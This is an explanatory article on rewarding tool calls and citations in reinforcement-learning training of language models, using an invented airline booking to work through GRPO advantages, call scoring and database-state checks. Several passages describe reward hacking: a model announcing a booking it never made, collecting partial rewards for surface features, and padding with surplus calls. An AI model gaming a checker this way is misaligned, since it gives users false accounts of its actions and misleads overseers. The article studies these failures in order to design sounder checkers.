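# Rewarding tool use and citation in language-model training: how API calls and cited passages are checked

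## From a check to a training signal

Language models increasingly act through software. A model connected to an airline's systems can search flights, book a seat or look up a fare rule by writing a short structured request that an ordinary program carries out. Developers train models for this work partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same task several times, a checker gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The checker, which papers also call a verifier or a grader, can be a program or a second language model.

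In this kind of training, the developer's goals affect the model only through the checker. If the checker only tests whether the assistant wrote a polite confirmation, the model is trained to write polite confirmations, regardless of what the developer intended.

### Tool calls, retrieval and rollouts

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* defines a tool as functionality that a developer offers to a model, such as a weather lookup or a refund function. For each tool, the developer writes a tool schema that gives the tool's name and purpose and lists its arguments with their types. Schemas use JSON, a plain-text notation for structured data. They can limit an argument to a fixed set of values or forbid any argument they don't list.

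The developer's application sends the model the customer's request and the schemas. The model responds with a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and a value for each argument. The application, not the model, runs the matching code and sends back the result. The model can make more calls in the same way if the task needs them, and then it replies to the customer.

Retrieval works the same way, except that the result is text. The model sends a query, a search program returns passages from a collection of documents, and the model writes its answer with those passages in its context. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to reward tool use, counts search engines as tools alongside calculators and code interpreters. A citation links a statement in the answer to one of the passages.

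A rollout, or trajectory, is one complete attempt at a task, from the first message to the last. Qian and colleagues write it as a chain of steps, each containing the model's reasoning, the calls it made and the results that came back. In a conversation, the rollout also includes the customer's messages. A rollout also has effects outside its transcript; a booking, for example, changes a database. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that writes checkers automatically, distinguishes three kinds of evidence: the transcript, the state of the environment before the attempt, and its state afterwards. What a checker can establish depends a good deal on which of these it can read.

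### A booking and a fare rule

In this invented example, a customer asks an airline's assistant for the cheapest direct economy flight from Boston to Denver on 14 November, with one checked bag. She also asks whether the fare is refundable, and under which rule.

The flight search returns three options. HX212 flies direct for $189, HX480 flies direct for $164, and HX655 costs only $139 but stops in Chicago. The right booking call therefore has these five arguments:

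```json
{"name": "book_flight",
 "parameters": {"customer_id": "C-3071",
                "flight": "HX480",
                "date": "2026-11-14",
                "cabin": "economy",
                "bags": 1}}
```

A search of the fare rules returns rule 7.2: "Economy fares are refundable in full within 24 hours of booking. After 24 hours, only taxes are refundable." The correct rollout makes the booking call once, tells the customer that she can get a full refund within 24 hours of booking and only the taxes back after that, and cites rule 7.2.

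The setting resembles *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark researchers use for customer-service agents. Its airline half has 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 13 tools. A language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow a policy document. The designers phrased each customer's wishes so that only one final database is right. Here, the request for the "cheapest direct flight" ensures this. If the customer had asked for "something cheap", both HX480 and HX212 might be acceptable, and a checker that accepts only one answer could reject a good booking. Our example also requires a citation, whereas τ-bench checks the agent's replies only for required pieces of text.

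### Four questions for the checker

A checker can ask four things about an attempt at this task:

1. Was the booking call well formed, and were its arguments correct?
2. Did the booking happen?
3. Does the cited text exist?
4. Does the cited text support the claim?

A program can check the call against the schema to confirm that all five arguments are there, that the number of bags is an integer, and that "economy" is a cabin the airline sells. OpenAI also offers a strict mode that makes calls conform to the schema, and recommends leaving it on. But a call with three bags and a call with one both fit the schema. To catch a wrong number of bags, the task writer has to record a reference call with the correct arguments, which the program compares with the model's call. The booking software may not stop the mistake either. In τ-bench, the software rejects a payment method that is missing from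 the customer's profile, but it leaves the agent to work out how many bags the customer must pay for, even though the policy has rules about this.

A program can also check whether the booking happened, provided that it reads the database. As Zhang and colleagues point out, an assistant can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it. Only the database shows whether it did, so in their system the database overrides the transcript when both bear on a requirement. Yao and colleagues compute the reward as r = r_action × r_output. r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's replies contain every required piece of information, so the reward is 0 if either check fails. They concede that a reward of 1 does not prove that the agent behaved well. An agent may make the right change without first getting the customer's explicit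 consent, which the policy requires, and the final database will be the same as if it had asked.

A program can check whether the cited text exists without understanding fares. It looks for rule 7.2 in the document and searches that rule for the quoted words. If the assistant has made up a rule 9.4, the program won't find it.

Checking whether a passage supports a claim requires reading the two together. Suppose the assistant quotes rule 7.2 word for word and then tells the customer that she can get a full refund at any time. The quotation is exact, but the answer is wrong. Testing for required text does not help much, since "refundable only after 24 hours" contains the string "24 hours" but reverses the rule. Training produces far too many rollouts for people to read, so a language model usually judges whether the passage supports the claim.

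Other rules for booking assistants divide in a similar way. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 policies for a simulated flight-booking service and a check for each. Sixteen of the checks are plain programs. The other four used a language-model judge during training because they depend on meaning: whether the assistant mentioned a premium option, suggested a round trip, obtained explicit confirmation, or disclosed internal pricing. This division is not fixed, since the researchers rescored all their results with programs alone after a study with human labels. Because the policies cover the conduct of bookings, the sixteen-to-four split doesn't indicate how much citation checking programs could do.

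### How a score changes the model

Assume the simplest reward, 1 if the answer to all four questions is yes and 0 otherwise. A widely used way to learn from such scores is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The model produces a group of rollouts for the same task, and the checker scores each one. GRPO then computes an advantage for every rollout, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

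advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. In work on tool use the groups tend to be smaller, because a rollout with many calls is expensive. Qian and colleagues used four, and so did Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, who trained models on the airline tasks of τ-bench. Here is a group of four for the Denver booking:

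| Rollout | What the assistant does | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Books HX480 and explains rule 7.2 correctly | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | Books HX655, which has a stop | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | Announces a booking on HX480 and explains rule 7.2 correctly, but never makes the booking call | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | Books HX480 but cites a rule 9.4 that does not exist | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25. Rollout A lies 0.75 above it and the others lie 0.25 below. The squares of these distances add up to 0.75, a quarter of that is 0.1875, and its square root, 0.433, is the standard deviation. Dividing 0.75 by 0.433 gives +1.73, and dividing −0.25 by 0.433 gives −0.58. (Software that divides the sum of squares by three instead of four gets a standard deviation of 0.5, and advantages of +1.5 and −0.5. The signs stay the same.)

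*COPO* (2025), a paper on a related method, summarizes GRPO as raising the probability of rollouts with above-average rewards and lowering the probability of the others. Every token in a rollout (a token is a word or a piece of one) gets the advantage of the whole rollout. Training then adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens of A, which have a positive advantage, become more likely in their context, and the tokens of B, C and D, which have a negative one, become less likely. A clipping rule keeps a single update from changing the model very much.

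A single reward for a whole rollout treats its good and bad steps alike. Rollout D contains a good booking call, but training suppresses it along with the invented rule. Some methods therefore also give rewards to individual turns. Modecrua and colleagues used one of these methods to raise a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 58.0% to 69.5% on a separate set of airline tasks.

The size of a rollout's advantage depends on the share p of its group that passes. A passing rollout gets √((1 − p)/p) and a failing one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). If three rollouts in four pass, each pass gets +0.58 and the single failure gets −1.73. A lone pass among 64 rollouts gets +7.94. GRPO therefore gives a rollout more weight when its outcome is rare in the group, which is sensible when the rare outcome is a first success at a hard task.

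When all four rollouts receive the same reward, whether they all passed or all failed, the rewards provide no training signal, because each one equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) According to *RePO* (2025), a paper on reusing earlier samples in GRPO, the problem is most apparent in tasks that are much too easy or much too hard. An assistant that always fails to book the Denver flight gets no training signal from this reward, however often it tries. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, notes that such groups are common even when the checker makes no mistakes, and that some training recipes discard them.

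### Why a checker's errors weigh more in training

Suppose a developer replaces the checks on the call and the database with a check that the assistant's final message confirms a booking on HX480. Rollout C then passes, even though it booked nothing. In an evaluation, this error raises the model's score from one in four to two in four and may lead someone to the wrong conclusion, but it doesn't change the model.

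In training the rewards are now 1, 0, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1, so training reinforces the fake booking as strongly as the real one. On a harder task, where no rollout gets everything right, only the fake would pass, and it would receive +1.73, the largest advantage possible in a group of four. The updated model then fakes bookings more often and earns more reward for them. If this goes on until all four rollouts in a group fake the booking, all four score 1 and the training curve shows a perfect score, but every advantage is zero, so the group provides no signal against faking. Reward hacking is the usual name for gaining reward through a flaw in the checker instead of doing the task.

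Rejecting a correct rollout also harms training. If the checker rejects rollout A because of a harmless difference in how it wrote the date, all four rollouts in the original group score zero and the model learns nothing from its one success. If another correct rollout in the group passes, A gets a negative advantage, and training pushes the model away from a correct booking.

Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives. The mathematics holds for any reward of 0 or 1, not only in the airline example. *DeepSeekMath* had already warned that the training methods of its day fully trusted the reward signal, although no one can guarantee that the signal is reliable on complex tasks. It cites a data set in which about 20% of the labels were wrong, even though well-trained annotators produced them.

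A checker does not have to be perfect, but it matters whether its errors follow a pattern. Suppose it accepts 10% of wrong attempts and rejects 20% of correct ones, purely at random. A wrong attempt then earns 0.1 on average and a correct one 0.8. The gap is 0.7 instead of the 1 that a perfect checker would give, but correct attempts still earn more, and random errors give the model no trick to learn. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with clean rewards. A Llama model in the same study collapsed at 30%.

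*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) examined systematic errors, where a checker consistently misjudges outputs with a certain property, and found that they could slow training, stall it or make it collapse, depending on the type of error. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic tasks in which the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The trained model solved 0.6% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a faultless checker. When the checker made this error only half the time, it did no such harm, because including the word no longer earned more reward than solving the problem.

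The fake booking is the same kind of case as the "python" answers, because a checker that reads only the closing message will always accept it. It is harder to say how quickly a real airline assistant would find the trick, because the evidence is limited. Most of the experiments in the survey concern mathematics, and 44 of the 46 studies that train a model use one from the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi found audits of checkers for tool-using agents, but no training studies.

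## Checking the call: format, tool name and arguments

The checker has to find the tool call in the model's text, determine whether the airline's software would accept it, and compare it with the reference call that the task's author recorded. Most of this is routine programming. The hard parts are deciding how much reward to give a nearly correct call and whether two arguments that look different mean the same thing.

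### Finding and validating the call

During training, a model usually writes its reasoning, its tool calls and its message to the customer in one output, with tags around each part. The checker extracts the text between the tool-call tags and parses it as JSON. A single missing bracket makes the parsing fail, leaving no call to check.

In *ToolRL*, Qian and colleagues give a format reward of 1 if the output contains all the required tags in the right order, and 0 otherwise. In *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a model invents tool-use tasks for another copy to solve. *Tool-R0* divides the format reward into 0.3 for the tags, 0.3 for JSON that parses, and 0.4 for a call that the program can convert to its standard form.

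Models learn the format quickly. Paprunia, Kharidia and Doshi (2025), in *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning*, trained three small models and soon cut the reward for valid JSON from 0.5 to 0.125, out of a total of 1, so that tool names and arguments counted for more. It was harder to stop the models from wrapping correct calls in remarks such as "This is the correct tool call". A mild penalty failed, but a reward of zero for any text outside the JSON worked. After training, all three models wrote valid JSON in every test, but they got only 26.6%, 71.1% and 22.0% of the tests right.

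Once the call parses, the checker can validate it. In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) trained models against 20 simulated stateful services, including a travel-booking service. They scored each call on three equally weighted tests: whether the tool exists, whether all required arguments are present and have the right types, and whether the call runs without an error. A call that names a real tool but leaves out a required argument gets about 0.33. A call that passes the first two tests but fails when run gets about 0.66.

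If the assistant books HX480 for 15 November instead of 14 November, and the flight has seats on that day, the call passes all three tests and scores 1. The call is valid because the API accepts it, but it is incorrect because the customer asked for a different day. This error can be detected only by comparing the call with the reference call.

### Scoring the call against the reference

If the assistant makes several calls in one step, the checker must first pair them with the reference calls. For example, the assistant might search the flights and the fare rules together, while the reference lists the same two searches in the opposite order. Comparing them by position would mark both as wrong. Qian and colleagues therefore look for the pairing that gives the highest total score. Acikgoz and colleagues use a simpler method, going through the reference calls one by one and pairing each with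 the best remaining predicted call.

ToolRL's score for correctness has three parts. Write G for the reference calls and P for the model's calls. The first part measures the overlap of the tool names, where N_G and N_P are the sets of names in each:

r_name = |N_G ∩ N_P| / |N_G ∪ N_P|

The next part measures the overlap of the argument names, summed over the reference calls. Here g is a reference call and p is the model's call paired with it:

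r_param = Σ |keys(g) ∩ keys(p)| / |keys(g) ∪ keys(p)|

The last part counts the reference arguments whose values match exactly:

r_value = Σ (number of arguments k in g for which p[k] = g[k])

The highest possible total, S_max, is 1 for the tool names, plus 1 for each reference call, plus 1 for each reference argument. With R_max as the total that the best pairing achieves, the score is

R_correct = 6 × R_max / S_max − 3

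which runs from −3 to 3. Adding the format reward gives a total between −3 and 4.

The reference for the Denver booking is one call with five arguments, so S_max is 1 + 1 + 5 = 7. The call with the wrong date has the right tool name (1), the right argument names (1) and four right values (4), so it scores 6 × 6/7 − 3 = 2.14 out of 3. An all-or-nothing reward would give it 0. If the assistant instead leaves out the number of bags, the argument names overlap by 4/5 and the score falls to 1.97. If it gets everything right but adds a seat argument that the reference lacks, it scores 2.86.

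These scores don't reflect the consequences of an error. A wrong customer ID, which charges somebody else for the ticket, lowers the score as much as a wrong number of bags. The penalty for an error also shrinks as calls get longer, so a call with one wrong value among twenty still scores 2.73.

The correctness reward's range, from −3 to 3, matters because it sets the weight of correctness against the format reward. If correctness were the only reward, shifting or stretching its range would leave GRPO's advantages unchanged. When Qian and colleagues shrank the range to run from −1 to 1, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool calling, fell from 46.20% to 39.47%. Two models with 3 billion parameters lost between one and two percentage points.

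### Partial credit or all-or-nothing

People disagree about whether a wrong-day booking should earn 2.14 or 0. In one group of four attempts at the Denver booking, every call has the right tool and argument names. All four earn the same format reward, so it cancels out when the attempts are compared.

| Values right | ToolRL score | Advantage | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
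| 5 of 5 | 3.00 | +1.34 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 4 of 5 (wrong date) | 2.14 | +0.45 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 of 5 | 1.29 | −0.45 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.43 | −1.34 | 0 | −0.58 |

With partial credit, training reinforces the wrong-day booking, even though the same group contains a correct one. But partial credit helps when no attempt in the group is fully correct. An all-or-nothing reward then gives four zeros and no training signal, whereas partial credit still pushes the model towards the better attempts.

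How often all the attempts in a group receive the same reward depends on how often the model gets the whole call right. If it succeeds in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, 81% of groups of four contain no success. If it succeeds in 70%, fewer than 1% of groups contain no success, but in 24% all four attempts succeed, which is just as uninformative. *Each Prompt Matters* (Shopee LLM Team, 2025) reports that sampling more attempts per task reduced the rate of groups with identical rewards by 17%, but each additional attempt requires more computation.

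Qian and colleagues tested the question by making their reward stricter in stages. The figures are overall accuracy on the Berkeley leaderboard, in per cent:

| Reward for the call | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for every overlap and every right value | 46.20 | 52.98 | 44.10 |
| Tool names and argument names must match exactly; credit for each right value | 40.71 | 52.06 | 39.82 |
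| All the arguments of a call must match | 37.65 | 51.36 | 38.62 |
| Everything must match | 36.72 | 51.40 | 35.95 |

All three models scored higher with partial credit, by more than eight points for two of them and by about one and a half for the third. But even the strictest reward greatly improved on the untrained models' scores of 19.41%, 33.04% and 22.09%.

The gain also came from different skills in different models. Moving from the loosest to the strictest reward barely changed the smallest model's accuracy on one set of single-turn calls (77.96% against 76.44%), but its success at recognizing when no available tool fits the request fell from 56.44% to 12.24%. The Llama model showed the opposite pattern. Its recognition of unsuitable tools hardly changed, while its accuracy on the same set of calls dropped from 74.38% to 52.00%. So learning to fill in arguments doesn't fully explain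 the gain from partial credit.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, reached the opposite conclusion. Their reward is 1 if the format is right and the call matches the reference in its tool name and every argument, and 0 otherwise. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 84.82% on the single-turn parts of the leaderboard. The average was 83.74% with a partial reward of 0.2 for the right format, and 82.58% with another 0.2 for the right tool name. The gap was wider on requests from real users, 80.38% against 76.61%. The researchers attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model collects the partial rewards for surface features without producing a call that works.

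These results conflict less than the papers' conclusions do, because neither experiment tested the other paper's reward. Zhang, Dong and colleagues gave partial credit for the format and the tool name, but never for arguments. Under their partial reward, a booking with one wrong value earns 0.4, and so does a booking with five. This rewards the model for the easy steps but doesn't help it with the hard one, which is getting the arguments right. Qian and colleagues kept the separate format reward in every variant, so they never tested a reward that gives nothing unless the format and the call are both right.

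The models and data differed too. Qian and colleagues ran their comparison on models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters with 4,000 training examples. The 7-billion-parameter model already solved at least two-thirds of the test tasks before training, and its training data came from a pool of about 70,000 examples. Partial credit helps most in groups without a single success, and a weak model produces many of these, so a stronger model needs partial credit less. That would explain both results, and the ToolRL comparison fits this explanation. With the same data and training, replacing the strictest reward with the loosest raised the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's score by 9.5 points but the 3-billion-parameter model's by only 1.6. The Llama model, which was nearly as weak as the smaller Qwen before training, gained about eight. Qian and colleagues did not extend this comparison to a 7-billion-parameter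 model, so it doesn't show whether an all-or-nothing reward would win at that size.

Later work has mostly kept partial credit and moved more of it to the arguments. In Tool-R0, the tool name counts for 0.2, the argument names for 0.3 and their values for 0.5, so the wrong-day booking earns 0.9 out of 1. Paprunia and colleagues give 0.375 for names and 0.5 for arguments. *Teacher-Guided Tool Learning for Small Language Models via Bidirectional KL Constraints* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also adds a format reward to a correctness reward that gives partial credit for partly correct calls.

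This support is weaker than it may seem, because Tool-R0 shares several authors with ToolRL, and Gao and colleagues train on ToolRL's data. Gao and colleagues' results also show that partial credit may do little for a very weak model. With plain GRPO, a half-billion-parameter model improved only from 10.38% to 10.67% on a later version of the Berkeley leaderboard, although its score on another benchmark more than doubled. Gao and colleagues therefore add guidance from a larger model on low-scoring attempts.

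### When two values are the same

All of these rewards depend on testing whether two values are equal, and a naive test rejects good calls. For example, if two booking calls differ only in whether the date comes before or after the flight number, comparing them as text produces a mismatch. Zhang, Dong and colleagues avoid this by parsing both calls into dictionaries, which pair each argument name with its value, so the order doesn't matter. They count this as an advantage over supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce recorded answers token by token and so penalizes harmless reordering.

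Modecrua and colleagues use a function that compares arguments at every level of nesting. Before comparing them, it sorts lists of dictionaries, converts strings of digits into numbers so that "123" equals 123, and removes empty fields. Tool-R0's comparison also converts numbers, and it ignores differences in spacing.

Each of these conversions can go too far. Converting digits to a number is harmless for a count of bags, but it may turn the customer IDs 0123 and 123 into the same customer. An empty field can mean "no change" in one API and "delete this entry" in another. Ignoring order is usually fine for the passengers on a booking, but not for the flights in an itinerary. If the booking software requires an integer and the model sends "1" in quotation marks, a lenient comparison rewards a call that will fail. It is safer to validate the call as the model wrote it, then convert each argument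 with rules that fit it.

None of these conversions helps with dates. A date parser can match "14 November 2026" to "2026-11-14", but 11/12/2026 means 12 November in the United States and 11 December in Britain, so a checker that guesses will sometimes be wrong. It is better to require one date format in the schema, so that a call using another format fails validation with a stated reason instead of failing the comparison without explanation.

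Checking place names requires knowledge of the domain. The code NYC stands for the whole of New York, and JFK for one of its airports. In a flight search, either code may be acceptable if the customer doesn't care which airport she uses. If she asked for Kennedy, NYC is not an acceptable substitute, because the search can also return flights from Newark. Since the answer depends on the request, a table of equivalent codes is not enough, and the task's author has to record which values are acceptable for this customer.

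Free-text arguments are the hardest to check. Suppose the booking tool has a field for remarks, the reference contains "aisle seat if possible", and the assistant writes "Customer prefers an aisle seat". No sensible conversion makes these strings equal. Whoever writes the check can skip the field, test for the word "aisle" (which "no aisle seat" also contains), or use a language-model judge, which will sometimes be wrong.

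It is hard to say how much all this matters in practice. Modecrua and colleagues give a figure, but its meaning is unclear. They write in one place that their comparison "eliminates 23.5% false positives in action matching", which suggests that nearly a quarter of the matches were false, and in another that it "eliminates 23.5% of false positives", which suggests that nearly a quarter of the false matches disappeared. The paper gives no counts that would show which reading is right.

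It is also odd that the paper reports a reduction in false positives, which are wrong calls that the checker accepts. The differences that Modecrua and colleagues list (key order, number type and empty fields) make a plain comparison reject correct calls, which are false negatives. Treating more values as equal can turn rejections into acceptances, but not the reverse, so the function could have reduced false positives only if it replaced a comparison that was looser in some other way. The paper supports the claim that differences of form added noise to the reward, but 23.5% should not be quoted as a rate of either false positives or false negatives.

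The training results also don't isolate the effect of the new comparison. The model version that introduced it scored 68.0%, against 62.0% for the previous version, but it also had a different prompt and trained for 430 steps instead of 60.

### Surplus calls, and calls that should not happen

If a checker only looks for the reference call among the model's calls, the model has an incentive to make many. Paprunia and colleagues found that when the penalty was soft, their models added calls to hedge, because redundant calls still earned a small reward. Abdelaziz and colleagues describe the same incentive in any reward that measures how much of the reference the model has covered.

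Tool-R0 multiplies the score for the calls by 1 / (1 + 0.25 × extra calls). One extra call leaves 80% of the score, two leave 67%, and four leave half. Paprunia and colleagues scale the rewards for names and arguments by the number of expected calls divided by the number made. This is stricter when only one call is expected, because one extra call then halves the rewards.

Abdelaziz and colleagues allow some slack, since an assistant may have good reason to look something up. Their penalty begins only above a budget, which is the number of reference calls plus half that number, rounded up. A task with four reference calls has a budget of six. The penalty is one part of a reward with five:

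- validity, the three-part test above, with weight 0.5
- coverage, the share of reference steps that the model completed in an order that respects their dependencies, with weight 0.5
- the penalty for surplus calls, with weight 0.15
- the share of the model's calls whose tool names occur in the reference, with weight 0.2
- the share of argument values that match, with weight 0.1

Coverage compares the names of the arguments but not their values. The wrong-day booking therefore gets full marks for everything except the last item, where it gets 0.8, and its total is 1.28 out of 1.30. This 0.02 loss can still matter because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the attempts in a group differ only in the date, one correct booking among three wrong ones gets an advantage of +1.73. If they also differ in which tools they call or how many steps they complete, those larger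 differences increase the standard deviation, and the date has little effect on the advantage.

When Abdelaziz and colleagues removed the value matching and retrained a 4-billion-parameter model, its score on *τ²-bench*, a successor to τ-bench, fell from 28.6 to 24.5, but its score on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley leaderboard rose from 29.0 to 30.6. Removing the slack in the budget had a clearer effect, lowering the leaderboard score to 22.4, below the 25.0 that the model reached with no penalty for surplus calls.

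Counting calls can miss errors, however. Suppose the assistant books the right flight twice. For a task with one reference call the budget is two, so the second booking is not penalized, and if the service accepts it, the total is the full 1.30. ToolRL's formulas, as printed, also give this double booking full marks, because they compare sets of tool names, which do not record repeats. An extra search of the fare rules, by contrast, would lower ToolRL's score to 2.57. Tool-R0 takes off 20% in both cases. None of these rules distinguishes a search, which can be repeated freely, from a booking, which charges the customer's card.

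Sometimes the model should make no call, for example when the customer asks to fly to Denver without naming a day or wants something that no tool can do. ToolRL's formula for tool names becomes 0/0 when there is no reference call and no predicted call, so a program needs a separate rule for this case. Abdelaziz and colleagues give a reward of 1 if the model makes no call and 0 if it makes any. About 8% of their 13,517 training examples require no call. This proportion must be chosen carefully, because a model that never calls a tool would pass every one of these examples.

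### One reference, several right answers

All of these comparisons assume that the reference call is correct, but language models wrote much of the data that researchers use to train tool use. Zhang, Dong and colleagues discarded examples that did not parse or that called a tool missing from the list, which cut one set of single-turn examples from 10,500 to 8,183. This filter removes invalid reference calls, but it would keep a valid one with the wrong date.

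Acikgoz and colleagues try to catch such errors in the tasks their system invents. They reward the task-writing model when each argument value in the reference also appears in the customer's request, and they keep only tasks on which the solving model's answers agree with the reference. The rule about values suits simple requests, but it would count against the Denver booking because the flight number HX480 comes from the search results, not the customer's request.

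Even a correct reference records only one way of doing the task. An assistant could look up the customer's profile before it searches for flights, or search twice with different filters. ToolRL and Tool-N1 both split longer conversations into single steps, show the model the recorded conversation up to that point, and compare its next call with the recorded one. A reasonable call therefore counts as an error if the recorded assistant made a different one at that step. The dependency rule in *Synthesize and Reward* allows more variation. It fixes the order of two steps only when one needs the other, such as a booking that needs the flight number from a search. Its budget also allows a few lookups, but the model still has to make the recorded calls.

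Suppose the airline also has a tool for adding bags to an existing booking. One assistant books HX480 for the right day with no bags, then adds the bag in its next call. Another books HX480 with one bag for the wrong day. Each booking call has four of the five values right, so ToolRL gives both 2.14, and an all-or-nothing reward gives both 0. An author can add the two-call sequence as a second reference, but only if they think of it. Comparing the databases at the end would distinguish the two assistants without a list of acceptable sequences.

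## Checking the result: did the booking happen?

A state check skips the calls and compares the airline's database after the conversation with the database as it should be.

### Comparing two databases

In the airline domain of τ-bench, the check works like this:

1. A program loads a fresh copy of the airline's database.
2. A language model playing the customer makes a request. The assistant replies, asks questions and calls tools. Six of the 13 tools can change the database, and the others only read it.
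3. The customer model ends the conversation by writing a stop marker.
4. The program runs the reference actions on a second fresh copy. These are the changes that the task's author recorded as correct. The Denver booking has only one, the call to `book_flight`.
5. The program compares the two databases. The result is r_action, the first factor in the reward.

This works because the tools are deterministic, so the same action on the same database always has the same effect. Real booking software might record the time and a random confirmation code with each booking, so two correct bookings would never be identical. A checker for such a system has to fix these values in advance or leave them out of the comparison.

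The comparison covers the whole database, so it also detects unwanted changes to other records. If the assistant books HX480 correctly but also cancels another of the customer's reservations, r_action is 0.

The customer model receives a private instruction that describes who the customer is and what she wants. It also receives the conversation, but not the tool calls. If the assistant falsely announces a booking on HX480, the customer model will probably thank the assistant and end the conversation, so the customer's apparent satisfaction is poor evidence that the booking exists.

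Any gap in the instruction can lead to more than one final database. If it doesn't name a payment method, for example, the customer model may use one card in one conversation and another in the next. Yao and colleagues looked for such gaps by running an agent on each draft task, reading the conversation and rewriting the instruction. They ran every task in the benchmark's retail half more than 40 times and inspected those that the agent rarely or never solved. This takes a lot of work, and the airline half has only 50 tasks. If the recorded actions are wrong, the expected database is wrong and the checker rejects every correct attempt.

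### Why the reward is a product

The customer also asked about refunds. Answering her doesn't change the database, so the answer is checked by r_output, the test for required text. In one retail task, the customer asks how much she would save in each of two ways, so the assistant's messages must contain "54.04" and "41.64". For the Denver booking, the required text could be "24 hours" and "7.2".

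Multiplying the two factors matters because each check is easy to pass alone on some tasks. When a customer only asks a question, an assistant that does nothing leaves the database in the correct state, so only r_output detects the missing answer.

Averaging the two checks would give half the reward to an assistant that passed only one. Suppose that in a group of four attempts at the Denver booking, two assistants explain the refund rule but only pretend to book, and the other two do neither. The average gives rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the two that pretended get an advantage of +1. With the product, all four get 0, so the group provides no training signal, but training doesn't reinforce pretending to book.

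The table shows how the product scores seven attempts at the Denver booking.

| What the assistant does | Final database | Required text | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the fare rules before the flights, books HX480 and explains rule 7.2 | matches | present | 1 |
| Books HX480 without the bag, then adds it | matches | present | 1 |
| Says "booked" but makes no booking call | differs | present | 0 |
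| Books HX480 for 15 November | differs | present | 0 |
| Books HX480 twice | differs | present | 0 |
| Books HX480 before the customer has agreed to pay | matches | present | 1 |
| Books HX480 and says that rule 7.2 allows a full refund at any time, paid within 24 hours | matches | present | 1 |

The first five rewards are correct. Looking things up doesn't change the database, so the assistant can search in any order and any number of times. The second attempt passes as long as the database stores only the current state of each booking. If it also kept a history of changes, the two databases would differ and the checker would reject a good result.

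The last two rewards are wrong. Training gives the model no reason to ask for consent, and the false answer about refunds passes because it contains both required strings. The text check can also reject a correct answer. An assistant that offers a full refund "within a day of booking" gets 0 because it didn't write "24 hours".

The successor benchmark, τ²-bench, keeps both checks in its airline and retail domains. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains that an attempt there passes only if the database is right and the assistant has told the customer everything she needed to know. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added other kinds of check, and each task uses the ones that suit it. One kind tests whether a plain-language statement, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue", is true of the conversation. A statement like "the assistant asked for consent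 before booking" could catch the sixth attempt in the table, but the checker would have to understand the conversation.

Another kind of check, the assertion, tests one property of the final state. The benchmark's telecom tasks use only assertions. For example, a customer might have no mobile data because her phone is in airplane mode, and the assertion tests whether the service works at the end. Barres, Dong and colleagues built these tasks from small parts, each with a function that causes a fault, a function that repairs it and an assertion. They combined the parts into 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them. A program confirmed that each task's assertions hold after the full repair and that the task is not solved before the last step of the repair.

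An assertion for the Denver booking could check that this customer has exactly one active booking on HX480 on 14 November, in economy, with one bag. It would pass despite differences that don't matter, such as the history of changes. But it would also pass if the attempt cancelled her other reservation, unless another assertion checked for that.

### Matching only the actions that change something

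The final state doesn't show how the assistant reached it. Suppose the assistant books HX655 by mistake, cancels it and then books HX480. If the software deletes cancelled bookings, the final database is correct. A developer may still want to distinguish this attempt from one that was right the first time, especially where some mistakes can't be undone.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) checks the actions themselves, but only those that change something. The benchmark simulates a smartphone with 12 apps and 101 tools. Its designers labelled every tool as read or write. The verifier compares the write actions with a minimal reference sequence and ignores the read actions, so an assistant can search freely.

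The verifier first counts how often the assistant used each write tool. If the counts differ from the reference, the attempt fails immediately. Otherwise, the verifier looks for an assistant action that matches each reference action. Some arguments must match exactly, such as the email ID in a reply. For arguments that allow some freedom, such as the text of the email, a language-model judge decides whether the two versions are equivalent, following guidelines written for that tool.

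The order of two actions matters only if one depends on the other. When a task requires an action at a certain time, the assistant may act up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late. An attempt succeeds only if every reference action has a match among the assistant's actions.

In the Denver example, this method would reject the double booking at the counting stage. It could also catch two errors that τ-bench's reward misses. Gaia2 treats a message to the user as a write action, so the judge can compare the assistant's answer about refunds with a reference answer instead of searching it for "24 hours". A task writer could also record the request for consent as an action that must come before the booking.

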